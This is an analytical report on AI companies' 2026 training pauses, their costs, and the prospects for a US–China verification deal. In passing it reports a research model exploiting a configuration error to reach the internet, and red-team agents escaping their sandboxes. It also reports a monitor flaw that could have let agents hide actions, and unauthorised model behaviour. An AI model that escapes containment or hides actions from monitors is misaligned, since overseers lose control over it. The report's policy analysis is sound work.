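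In September a research model at OpenAI exploited a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet. The company suspended training and internal use of its frontier models for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. During the pause, it had teams of AI agents attack its own defences. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software, escaped from their isolated environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the problems they found and resumed training on 1 October.

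On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, the successor to the model it had just released, after its own researchers raised concerns about unauthorised behaviour, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* cited both this decision and the company's training pauses as evidence of its standards.

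Anthropic's last stop of the year was the only one to delay pretraining, the first stage of building a new model. StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, reproduces Amodei's explanation. The company moved the start of pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment work and to protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision and that he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied by January. Anthropic nevertheless released two new models, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November.

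At the same time, Amodei announced that whenever Anthropic trains a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using it for capability research. Safety, security and alignment work is exempt. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Amodei regards the delay as an experiment and a small first step towards a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

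| What stopped | How long | What the decision rested on |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's release of Mythos | February to June | The company's judgement that the model was too dangerous |
| OpenAI's work on Astra that fell short of new security standards | Under four weeks from warning to first release, though some jobs may have waited longer | A published rule about Critical capability |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks; the largest run waited until 28 August | An incident, and the evidence about Astra |
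| Some of Anthropic's training of unreleased models | Several weeks in the summer | Two incidents |
| OpenAI's training and internal use of frontier models | 11 days in September | An incident |
| OpenAI's release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned release shelved | Concerns raised by its researchers |
| Anthropic's pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, November to January | A higher standard that the company set itself |

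Only the slowdown of Astra clearly followed from a published capability threshold. OpenAI obeyed its rule and was allowed under it to go ahead within a month, once the company was satisfied with its safeguards. In most of the other cases, companies stopped because they were alarmed after something had gone wrong, or because the people in charge judged that they should. This is mildly encouraging about those people, but less encouraging about the rules, because different leaders could have carried on in most of these cases without breaking a published promise.

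### How six weeks can amount to three days

The AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, has modelled the effects of Anthropic's latest measures. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, reports that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the model slightly underestimates this. The 14-day rule would have a larger effect if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period in which AI progress takes off. It would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work, which is closer to human-level AI, by about four weeks.

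Delaying pretraining sets Anthropic back by less than the length of the delay, because the rest of the company keeps working. Researchers go on improving training methods, preparing data and running smaller experiments. When they start the run in January, they can use what they have learned since November, so the finished model should be better than the one Anthropic would have started in the autumn. The company mainly loses the help that the new model would have given its researchers had it arrived on time.

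A simple formula, much cruder than the group's simulation, shows the relation. If a stop lasts D days and a fraction f of normal progress continues meanwhile, then

effective delay = D × (1 − f).

Six weeks is 42 days, so an effective delay of two to three days implies that f, the share of progress that continues, is between 93 and 95 per cent. If the company had stopped half of its progress for those six weeks, it would have delayed dangerous AI by 21 days. Stopping all of its progress would have delayed it by 42 days.

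The waiting period is short, but it recurs with every new model and directly slows the process by which AI speeds up AI research. Suppose, using invented numbers, that ten new models appear in succession and each would make research 15 per cent faster than the one before. During each wait, researchers have to use the older model, so they work at 87 per cent of the speed they could have reached. They lose 1.8 days each time, or about 18 days over the ten models.

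This also means that a wait of fixed length delays progress more as AI contributes more to research. If a new model would double the speed of research, keeping it out of the laboratory for 14 days would delay progress by seven days instead of 1.8. A modest rule could therefore have a real effect near human level, but it would also be harder to keep, because a rival without such a rule would gain those seven days.

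The AI Futures Project wants AI research to pause as soon as possible, so it is not a neutral judge of partial measures. But Lifland calls the 14-day rule "non-negligible" and sees value in practising the technique. Days of delay also don't fully measure what Anthropic was trying to do. If better security stops a rival from stealing the new model, it protects the lead that any later pause would have to use up. The six weeks could therefore be worthwhile even if they did not delay dangerous AI at all.

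### What rivals, customers and investors did

Competitors kept announcing new models while OpenAI paused training in September. The pause began around the 20th. On the 22nd, ten days after Amodei had asked the whole industry to slow down, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5. On the 30th, a day before OpenAI resumed training, Google announced Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model, as 9to5Google reported. The two companies may not have been exploiting the pause, since a launch takes months to prepare and Google at first restricted access to its model. But these dates give no sign that one company's pause led another to hold back a product.

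Customers do not seem to have punished any company for stopping. Yeni Şafak's figures from the prospectus show that Anthropic's revenue grew by 145 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, even though the company held Mythos back for most of that quarter. Growth fell to 45 per cent in the third quarter. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled then relative to OpenAI, although OpenAI twice paused training that quarter. He blames a temporary drop in the quality of Anthropic's models and trouble over how Fable retains customers' data.

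Customers can switch models quickly. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, models that anyone can download handled more than half of the text traffic in August, up from 13 per cent in April, Yeni Şafak reports. Anthropic still took nearly two-thirds of the spending there. Buyers respond to the price and quality of the models on sale today, and a two-week halt in training affects neither until the next model is due. These stops are therefore weak evidence of how many customers a company would lose if it paused for a year.

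Anthropic's share price is no clearer a guide to what investors thought of the delay, because index funds had to buy the shares on 30 November whatever their managers thought of it. According to techtrenches.dev, the shares were up only about 7 per cent in the morning, when the delay was in the headlines, against 15.9 per cent at the close. That timing is consistent with index funds supplying much of the later rise, but doesn't prove it. Investors had been much more worried about slower growth. Anthropic's valuation fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to about $1.5 trillion in late October, Yeni Şafak reported, amid concerns about falling prices, free competitors and slowing sales. A long pause would bring back at least the concern about sales.

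### Whether anyone outside could tell

According to the same blog, people outside Anthropic have no clear way to know whether the November delay happened, because only the company saw the original start date, only it will see the run begin, and it alone decides when its security is good enough. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post suggested that the delay could be real but meaningless, because Anthropic might just have finished pretraining one set of models and be about to spend its computing power on later stages of training anyway. Another commenter replied that an employee would probably expose the company if it were using the announcement as cover for racing ahead.

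The prospectus is better evidence than the essay because a false statement in a prospectus can bring lawsuits. On 26 October, before the shares were on sale, Anthropic told investors that it had delayed pretraining of a new frontier model for more than a month to protect the weights from theft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026). Because of the legal risk, even techtrenches.dev accepts that the company moved something. The filing doesn't show how much of the delay was a sacrifice and how much was ordinary scheduling.

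Outsiders have also learned of pauses late. On 19 August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported Anthropic's claim that its guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. Within two weeks, Anthropic disclosed that it had also paused some training. OpenAI restarted in October but took three weeks to publish the details, in *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In a pilot review earlier in the year, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had found weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched the flaws affecting its safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

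The 14-day rule is even harder to check. Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which may use the new model at once, and what counts as capability research, which may not. Much work could count as either. For example, a better method for making a model follow instructions makes it both safer and more useful. Amodei suggests an outside evaluator could judge which work belongs in which category, but techtrenches.dev points out that he doesn't say whether anyone checks that the rule is followed or logs what the model does during the 14 days.

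Evaluators who work inside the company could close much of this gap, and Anthropic has begun to admit them. METR's researchers spent eleven weeks there between August and October, but they could publish only part of what they learned because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Such secrecy weakens even a sincere pause, because a company that would stop if its rival did can't tell that the rival has stopped.

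### From eleven days to an open-ended halt

In 2026, two leading AI companies gave something up for safety while their competitors kept releasing products, which refutes the most pessimistic form of the objection, that no leading company ever would. OpenAI halted its most important training twice. Anthropic held back its best model for four months and later delayed a training run even though nothing had gone wrong. Neither company waited for a law to require it.

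These stops were bearable because the companies could expect them to end soon. When a model escapes through a badly configured server, engineers can find the fault, repair it and test the repair, and the managers who approve the stop can expect training to resume within weeks. A company that paused at human level would have to wait until it had good reason to trust systems more capable than its own staff, which is a much vaguer condition. Lifland thinks this would take many years. A company that stops for 11 days forgoes little profit and can hardly lose its lead, but over several years it might lose both. No stop recorded in 2026 carried a comparable risk.

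The short pauses may have ended too early. OpenAI restarted its largest run in late August after weeks of work on its defences, and about three weeks later another model reached the internet. The second pause uncovered flaws that the first had missed. This is only one case, and no amount of testing finds every flaw, but it is what one would expect if the company that pays for each extra week of a pause also decides when the danger has passed.

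The year's events give mixed evidence on whether stopping gets harder as the stakes rise. Anthropic weakened its written promise as its business grew, which fits Dickens's argument. But both companies stopped more of their work as their models became more dangerous, presumably because their leaders now saw the danger as real. If each step towards human level brings such a scare, executives may become more willing to stop just as stopping becomes more expensive. That would help only if the scare came in time, and a model that hid its intentions well would not cause one.

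Practice may also help, because a company that has rehearsed a stop should find the next one easier. By September OpenAI had already worked out which jobs it could safely continue and which it had to move or halt, and Anthropic is now finding out what its capability researchers can do when they aren't allowed to use the newest model. But a company that has made several short, easy pauses may persuade itself and the public that it has already done enough.

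The leaders of both companies currently say they intend to accept limits or stop, but they have set no thresholds for a halt that would seriously hurt their businesses. On 30 November Altman and Brockman wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* that there should be limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, but they set no numerical limit and no date. In an essay published the same day, Amodei writes that he believes AI can be built safely and promises a complete halt otherwise: "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This is phrased as an if-then commitment, but the condition is a change in the beliefs of Amodei and his colleagues, whose fortunes and life's work depend on their not changing their minds.

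## Would rival states stop?

The companies that stopped work in 2026 did so for days or weeks. A government could make them all stop at once, and for years, so that none lost customers to another. But if the United States halted its laboratories and China did not, the United States could lose its lead in a technology that both countries regard as a strategic advantage. This is the first reason Amodei gives for opposing a pause.

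### Why stopping can look like surrender

Human-level AI would have military value almost by definition. It could do the work of a hacker, an intelligence analyst or a weapons designer, and a state could run as many copies as its chips allowed. A rival that relied on human specialists would need years to train each new one. Superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human level, could bring "an unmatched strategic advantage" to whoever builds and controls it, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how to protect American AI research from spies and saboteurs.

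Governments have already seen a small example in cyber operations. Anthropic's Mythos was still short of human level, but people across industry and government regard it as an unprecedented cyberweapon, able to break into government databases, financial institutions and healthcare programs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026).

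Faster growth could also bring military power. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) gives the example of two equal countries with advanced AI, one growing by 150 per cent a year and the other by 100 per cent. After ten years, the first is nine times as large as the second and could easily crush it. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, fears that the balance of power would shift so sharply towards the first nation with superintelligence that the race could end in a world war.

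A defence planner who believes that the country's independence depends on its lead in AI will see a one-sided pause as close to surrender. For that planner, even a modest chance of being overtaken can outweigh a large risk of catastrophe from continuing. The planner also has to worry that the other side has only pretended to stop.

Much of the public case for a decisive advantage comes from people with an interest in the race. Anthropic argues that democracies must lead in AI, and Chhabra (2025), testifying for the company in the US Senate, called access to advanced chips the most significant controllable factor that could let China close the gap. Both claims may be right, but Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors could not get advanced chips. An AI system is a military advantage only to a state that can control it, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face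 were not serving any state's foreign policy.

In a joint pause, both armies would keep their existing systems. Unlike in a one-sided pause, each would give up only a next generation that its rival would not have either.

The alarm over Mythos made AI look more like a weapon, but officials told the Los Angeles Times that it also led Washington and Beijing to explore an emergency channel. Jake Sullivan, national security adviser under President Biden, had urged the incoming Trump team to continue his talks with China but found it uninterested. In May 2026 he said that this had "all changed in the past few weeks".

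### What Amodei changed his mind about

In a January 2026 essay, Amodei called the idea of stopping AI, or even slowing it substantially, "fundamentally untenable". He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is simple and almost emerges by itself from enough data and computing power. He also argued that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would continue, because the technology is so valuable to them and nobody can enforce a promise to stop.

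By June, Amodei thought the situation had changed. Safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures that kept options open, such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei wrote that these measures had felt like all that was possible but were not enough, and that evidence of AI's power and risks had since become undeniable. His main example was Mythos, because it showed that frontier models could threaten banks, infrastructure and national security. According to Ojha's summary of the June essay in *Dario's Treebeard Problem*, Amodei's answer to the geopolitical problem was a coalition of democracies that would coordinate AI development, safety standards and access to chips.

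In September Amodei asked the democracies to govern the pace of AI, and the United States to seek coordination with China on safety while keeping its export controls. In November he wrote that AI developers had reached the "most treacherous stretch of the journey" and needed to slow down enough to get through it safely. Within ten months he had come to see slowing as necessary, though he still considered a pause infeasible and undesirable.

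He gives three reasons against a pause: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. Only the first concerns whether a pause is feasible rather than desirable, and it is an argument against the democracies pausing alone. If China also stopped, and inspectors could confirm it, the main authoritarian competitor would not build AI first. His argument therefore depends on his January claim that nobody could enforce a promise to stop. Whether anyone could is partly a technical question, which people who disagree with him have studied in detail.

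His change of mind is also a reason to be cautious about the word "infeasible". In January he used much the same word for slowing down, and by the end of the year his own company was slowing down a little.

### How long the American lead would last

ChinaTalk starts from Epoch AI's finding that Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average. Epoch dates models by their public release, but American companies often keep their best ones in-house for months, so ChinaTalk's writer would add about two months, for a lead of about nine. Both figures fall within Amodei's estimate of six to twelve months.

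The gap between American and Chinese companies would be roughly twice as wide if the Chinese ones had to work everything out for themselves. ChinaTalk compares them to a cyclist who rides close behind the leader and meets less wind. They can train their models on the answers of American ones (distillation). They can also adopt methods that Americans have already paid to test, and a few months later buy training data and practice tasks for a fraction of the original price. Some may also steal secrets, while others can learn what they need from blog posts.

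The top American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which ought to give them a lead of about 13 months. The Institute for Progress estimates that distillation lets the Chinese laboratories make up about half of that lead, or 6.5 months. ChinaTalk suspects that all the advantages of following, including distillation, make up slightly more.

These figures allow a rough calculation of what a slowdown would cost. Sixteen is two multiplied by itself four times, so each doubling of the advantage in computing power adds about 3.25 months. If k is the ratio of American to Chinese computing power, then

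lead in months = 3.25 × log₂(k) − 6.5.

At the present ratio of 16, the lead is 6.5 months. If a law made American companies give up half their computing power, the ratio would fall to 8 and the lead to about three months. If they gave up three-quarters, the lead would be zero according to the formula. In practice, some of it might remain, because Chinese companies would have less to copy as they drew closer. ChinaTalk similarly concludes that restricting computing power or automated research would eliminate a sizeable part of the American lead, but probably not all of it.

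Ordinary safety rules would reduce America's lead over China far less than a pause would. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates that they would add 1 or 2 per cent to the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold advantage in computing power to about 9.8 times. If each doubling of computing power is worth 3.25 months, America would lose about three days of its lead.

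An American slowdown could slow China as well, because Chinese companies learn from American models. If American companies stopped completely and Chinese ones kept advancing at their present rate, the Chinese companies would catch up in about seven months. If they had to rely entirely on their own computing power, they would need 13 or 14 months. The true figure is probably in between, because they would keep what they had already learned but run out of new American models to learn from.

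ChinaTalk makes the related argument that if American companies held each new model back for an extra six months, Chinese companies would have to wait six months longer to copy it, so the real gap might stay the same or even widen. But such delays would not slow the growth of capabilities, because the American companies could still use the models in-house.

IFP's estimate of copying is the weakest part of its analysis, because evidence is scarce and IFP relied partly on a few experiments by the Chinese company DeepSeek. American companies are also trying to stop the copying. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its defences have cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. If this reduction lasts, China will fall further behind, but it will no longer lose much from an American slowdown. The reduction may not last, because resellers in China offer access to Claude through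 foreign proxies, and distillers can still see a model's actions even when the company hides its reasoning.

The gap may also be smaller than the seven-month average where it matters most. Chinese companies are closest to the Americans in coding by AI agents, which they also seem to have copied most heavily. One campaign by Alibaba, aimed at software engineering and other long tasks, involved 151 million exchanges. AI research is mostly software work, so a system needs these skills to help build its successor. Once Chinese companies had AI that could do research as well as their own best people, they would depend much less on having somebody to follow. A pause at human level could therefore slow China less than the same pause would today.

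Even the longest of these estimates is too short for people who think making superintelligence safe will take many years. Lifland therefore argues that the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show Beijing that Washington was serious, and then negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, going as slowly as they could without losing and trying to slow China down. On the figures above, the negotiators would have about a year at most before the United States lost its lead, and with it much of its bargaining power.

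### Two designs for a deal

The AI Futures Project published its proposal, Plan A, in July 2026 as a story about the years to 2040. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the supply of AI chips and slow development enough for safety research to keep up. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned about superintelligence, published an older and stricter proposal. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a halt that could last for decades.

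| | Plan A | Draft agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Training | Companies may train models up to a ceiling on capability, which both countries raise together | No training above 10²⁴ operations; between 10²² and 10²⁴, only with approval and monitoring |
| Chips | Nearly all go to data centres that both countries audit | Any group equivalent to more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips must be in a monitored site |
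| Research | Companies publish it | The agreement bans work that leads towards superintelligence or makes cheating easier to hide |
| If the deal breaks down | Each side can destroy the computing power that the other has added since the deal | Members impose sanctions and, if those fail, disrupt the offender's project by other means |
| End of the limits | About 2040 in the story, later if AI is still not safe | When AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous |

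The operations in the table are the individual calculations a computer performs while training a model. The draft sets a low upper limit, about a quarter of the operations used to train DeepSeek's R1 model, which was released in January 2025. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so a university department could still own a few chips without inspectors.

Both designs depend on frontier AI needing thousands of expensive, specialised chips. The first task is to find the existing chips. Most are in data centres that are hard to hide, because they are the size of small cities and each uses a power plant's worth of electricity. Governments can look for the rest using the sales records of the companies that design and make them. The draft agreement adds intelligence work, reports from whistleblowers and inspections at short notice. New chips are easier to track because only a few companies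 design them and only a few factories make them.

Inspectors then have to establish what the chips are doing. Under the draft agreement, they start by distinguishing training from inference, which is running a finished model. They would need constant physical access to the chips until engineers had built tamper-resistant devices to do the checking. Astral Codex Ten reports that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* lists what is still missing, including equipment that would restrict existing chips to inference and ways to audit a company's AI without exposing its secrets. Plan A estimates that the first hardware would cost less than $10 billion and that later monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 per cent to the price of each new data centre, which is cheap by the industry's standards.

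Checking research is harder, since it can happen in somebody's head. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance the frontier, few enough for governments to interview them and protect those who report violations. Inspectors would also examine the medium-sized training runs that the agreement allows. If a run used a method not on the approved list, somebody had probably done forbidden research.

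Plan A would have companies publish how they train their models, while keeping customers' conversations private. This would let outsiders spot dangerous practices and safety researchers build on one another's work. It would also remove much of the reason to race for better methods, because every competitor would get them.

Plan A includes a safeguard in case the deal collapses. Both countries would keep building data centres during a long slowdown, so if the deal failed they would race with perhaps ten or a hundred times as much computing power as before. To prevent this, each country would hold a kill switch for the other's new data centres. Alternatively, both would build them in third countries, with the Americans building in Mongolia, for example, and the Chinese in Canada, so that the rival could destroy them without killing anyone. This might work as a deterrent, but by then much of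 each economy would depend on those data centres, and few presidents would willingly give a rival the means to shut them down.

Plan A includes a pause at roughly human level. In the mid-2030s, the two countries stop at AI that matches the best human experts, which is somewhat above this report's definition of human level, and spend about ten years using it to work on safety. Inspectors have been at work for years by the time the pause begins, so neither country has to trust the other when the temptation to keep going is greatest.

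Scher and colleagues object to delaying the agreement itself until AI reaches human level. Today inspectors could concentrate on training, because finished models are not dangerous enough to need the same control. Once somebody has trained a system that can do catastrophic harm or automate AI research, inspectors would also have to control how people use it, which would be far more intrusive. Such a system might also find ways to train its successor on fewer chips.

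### Whether a secret project could escape

The AI Futures Project estimates that the two countries could account for 98.5 per cent of existing chips. A government determined to cheat might hide the remaining 1.5 per cent and train a military AI on those chips. The project calculates that the government would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

That figure depends heavily on how fast training methods improve. Suppose that training a dangerous model with today's methods would take every AI chip China has. A secret project with 1.5 per cent of those chips would need methods 67 times as efficient. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, the secret project could train the model in less than four years. If the deal slowed the yearly improvement to a factor of 1.5, it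 would take a little over ten years.

The same trend would undermine the draft agreement's thresholds. In a little more than four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take only 10²², the level below which nobody needs approval. The draft agreement restricts research for this reason, though its authors admit that doing so is normally a bad idea. A single discovery could also bring several years of progress at once, without warning. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, was worth about two years of ordinary progress.

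Plan A is more vulnerable here, because publishing research would give a secret project every new method. In the discussion under *AI 2040*, which announced the plan, a critic argued that researchers who can share ideas freely will probably find a way to build superhuman AI on modest hardware, after which controlling data centres would not help. A member of AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2040*, replied that the plan does try to slow such progress, and that secrecy would make it harder for the public to judge the risks. Both points are fair, but the plan needs both openness and slow progress, and openness makes progress harder to slow.

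Secretly training a frontier model outside data centres looks much less feasible than hiding a data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, the largest successful training run on chips spread across several sites has reached only about 0.1 per cent of frontier scale. Plan A estimates that training a frontier model on ordinary devices would take 5 to 10 per cent of all the phones and computers in the world. A state with a hidden building full of chips is therefore a greater threat to a treaty than the person in a garage whom Dickens describes.

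### Whether either country would sign

China has some reason to like Plan A. Its government also worries about disruption and loss of control, and an enforced tie would suit it because it is behind. The United States might refuse because a tie would end its lead. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, argues that the plan wins China over with access to American methods and time to catch up, which are the concessions the United States is least likely to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, China would see it as containment, and even good inspections could not resolve the dispute over who should be ahead.

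People who attended talks between the American and Chinese governments in Switzerland in 2024 told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese delegation dismissed American concerns about runaway AI as academic and turned to export controls. Sullivan said that Chinese officials naturally view any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". Amodei's proposal to combine safety cooperation with a ban on chip sales would have to overcome that suspicion.

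The two countries in Friedman's dilemma share a danger as well as competing for an advantage. The dilemma would be hard to escape if only the advantage were at stake, but a government that thought racing might well kill its own citizens could accept a tie, or even a small disadvantage. Scher and colleagues base their proposal on this reasoning. They acknowledged in 2025 that neither government was worried enough to stop, and they propose starting with less demanding steps, such as measures to build confidence, and adding restrictions as concern grows.

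The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A has no procedures for making decisions. The plan explains at length how each country would see the other's computing power, but not how they would settle a dispute. The two governments would have to agree repeatedly on when AI was safe enough to raise the ceiling, and each would know which answer favoured its own companies. The first serious dispute over a safety test could end the pause, even if both governments had signed a treaty.

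Scher and colleagues expect that if only the United States and China agreed to stop, another country would reach the frontier within a couple of years. They think the two could get almost every other country to join by offering security guarantees and access to AI, and by threatening sanctions.

Plan A puts the chance that something like it happens at 5 to 20 per cent, and Kokotajlo thinks the risk of total catastrophe would still be about 15 per cent if it did. He now favours regulating American companies first and inviting China to match the rules, because he too believes that slowing the United States would slow China.

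### What the two governments have done

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI risks, but neither has offered to slow down. Their first real agreement on AI came in Peru in November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons. Unofficial talks began earlier, and CISS, a security institute at Tsinghua University in Beijing, has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution since 2019.

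In May 2026, after the alarm over Mythos, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing to launch an official dialogue. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said one aim was to keep powerful models from "non-state actors", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. The two governments can share that aim without slowing their own AI development.

In Washington in September, Trump and Xi agreed to set up the US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue and a channel for warning each other about serious incidents. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", so the dialogue's name doesn't mean that they discussed AI beyond human level. The Greek technology site InfoCom noted in *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας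 για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026) that the announcement did not specify when the channel would start, which incidents would justify using it, or what information each side would share.

Experts who spoke to the American broadcaster Voice of America expected the planned US-China channel to deal with accidents such as an AI agent breaking into foreign computers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need rules requiring its own companies to report such incidents. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, thought the September summit's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow.

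China's Foreign Ministry called the dialogue an "important pathway" and repeated that the United Nations should have a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Bessent said in a November speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, the Russian state outlet Sputnik reported in *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Of everything officials have mentioned, this exchange comes closest to what a pause would need, because two countries can't agree when to stop or resume without some agreement on how to measure danger.

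Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported Bessent's account of their agreement. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quoted him more fully. He said that people should take part in "any" military decision made by AI, and then that AI should not be autonomous in "major" military actions, which is a weaker rule. The Chinese news agency Xinhua reported that Xi had called for the two countries to keep AI under human control. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) went further, but the phrase "minimum guardrails" appears in neither Bessent's words nor Xinhua's, as Rediff gives them.

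A promise to keep people in charge of weapons would be very hard to check. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, 2025) finds workable ways to verify some international AI agreements but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for mobile devices such as AI-enabled weapons. No army wants foreign inspectors reading the software in its drones. A limit on training in large data centres would be easier to verify, but the two presidents have not proposed one.

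On the same day, Trump told the leaders at the Asia-Pacific summit that AI was almost completely good but needed careful handling. According to The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026), he then said the United States opposed global regulation "or anything to control or stifle SI" and would not allow it. Xi has asked for more cooperation than Trump has, but mainly over access to the technology. In July he said AI should not be "a solo performance by a single country" and offered to help developing nations build up their own AI.

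The dispute over chips, which ended the 2024 talks in disappointment, also continues. On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting, Washington announced licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, to stop Chinese companies from using them in data centres there. Beijing threatened countermeasures, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. But Trump suggested that Nvidia might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Any such sale would shorten America's lead, and so the time it could later pause before China caught up.

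IFP recommends using the official dialogue to write joint guidelines for periods of rapid AI progress and to prepare verification methods. Neither country would have to promise to slow down first, and verification equipment would be closer to ready if they later wanted to slow down. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

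## Could rules prepared in advance make a later pause hold?

Anthropic could withdraw its pledge to stop because nobody else had a say in it. One reply to the critics of waiting is to make the decision early and prevent companies from reversing it on their own. Congress could pass a rule while human-level AI still seems far enough off that a halt would appear to sacrifice little. A company that later wanted to carry on would have to defy a regulator, accept a heavy penalty or persuade politicians to change the law.

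### Houses on a flood plain

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if it is the best plan today but will no longer be the best when the time comes to carry it out. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a flood plain in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). A government wants nobody to build there, so it announces that it won't pay for dams. People build anyway, because they expect the government to relent. Once the houses are standing, protecting them is better than letting them flood, so the government pays for the dams.

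Anthropic has $900.9 billion of purchase commitments and leases, and the larger such commitments are, the more a halt would hurt. If AI companies believed that Congress would stop them at human level, they would order fewer chips and sign shorter leases, so a halt would hurt them less. If they didn't believe it, they would build as if no halt were coming, and Congress would then face companies, lenders and pension funds that a halt might ruin. By that time, giving way might be the reasonable choice. Much of the rule's effect would therefore come before its date arrives, but only if people expect it to hold.

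Several things could make a rule prepared in advance more likely to hold. A law is harder to change than a company policy. An enforcer outside the company loses no sales when the company stops. An automatic trigger starts the halt as soon as a measurement crosses a set threshold, without requiring another decision from managers, who might talk themselves out of it. Finally, whoever breaks the rule has to lose more than they gain.

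In the inequality from the first section, a penalty F for continuing goes on the left:

r × L + F > P + q × V.

A law that covers every competitor also lowers q, the chance that a rival takes over, and this can matter more than the penalty. In the earlier example with a threatening rival, the left side was 30 and the right side 40, so the penalty F would have to exceed 10. If the law stopped all the rivals, q would fall to zero, the left side would be 60 and the right side 20, and the company would stop without any penalty. But an American law can stop only the rivals within its reach.

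### Preparing without promising

In July 2026, AI company employees signed an open letter asking the US government to help create the tools for slowing automated AI research, which is less than asking for a rule. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter from their official accounts. Fist and Khan find three claims in it: that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would pose serious risks, and that building the option to slow down is a good response. In its longer report, IFP concludes that the first claim has empirical support, while the other two rest more on qualitative arguments.

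The option to pause is worth having because a government without inspectors or tests can't enforce a pause even if it wants one. But the letter doesn't commit anyone to using them, and it leaves the decision to pause until later, when the temptation to continue would be greatest.

IFP's own programme comes closer to a commitment. The government would set thresholds in advance for the kinds of automated research likely to pose severe risks. If a company crossed one, the government would give it incentives to move chips and staff to safety research or to spreading existing AI. Most of the programme's 23 measures prepare for such a crossing. IFP proposes giving the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing body, at least $84 million a year, about nine hours of Anthropic's revenue at its October run rate. It also proposes building a data centre whose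 workings outsiders could fully verify.

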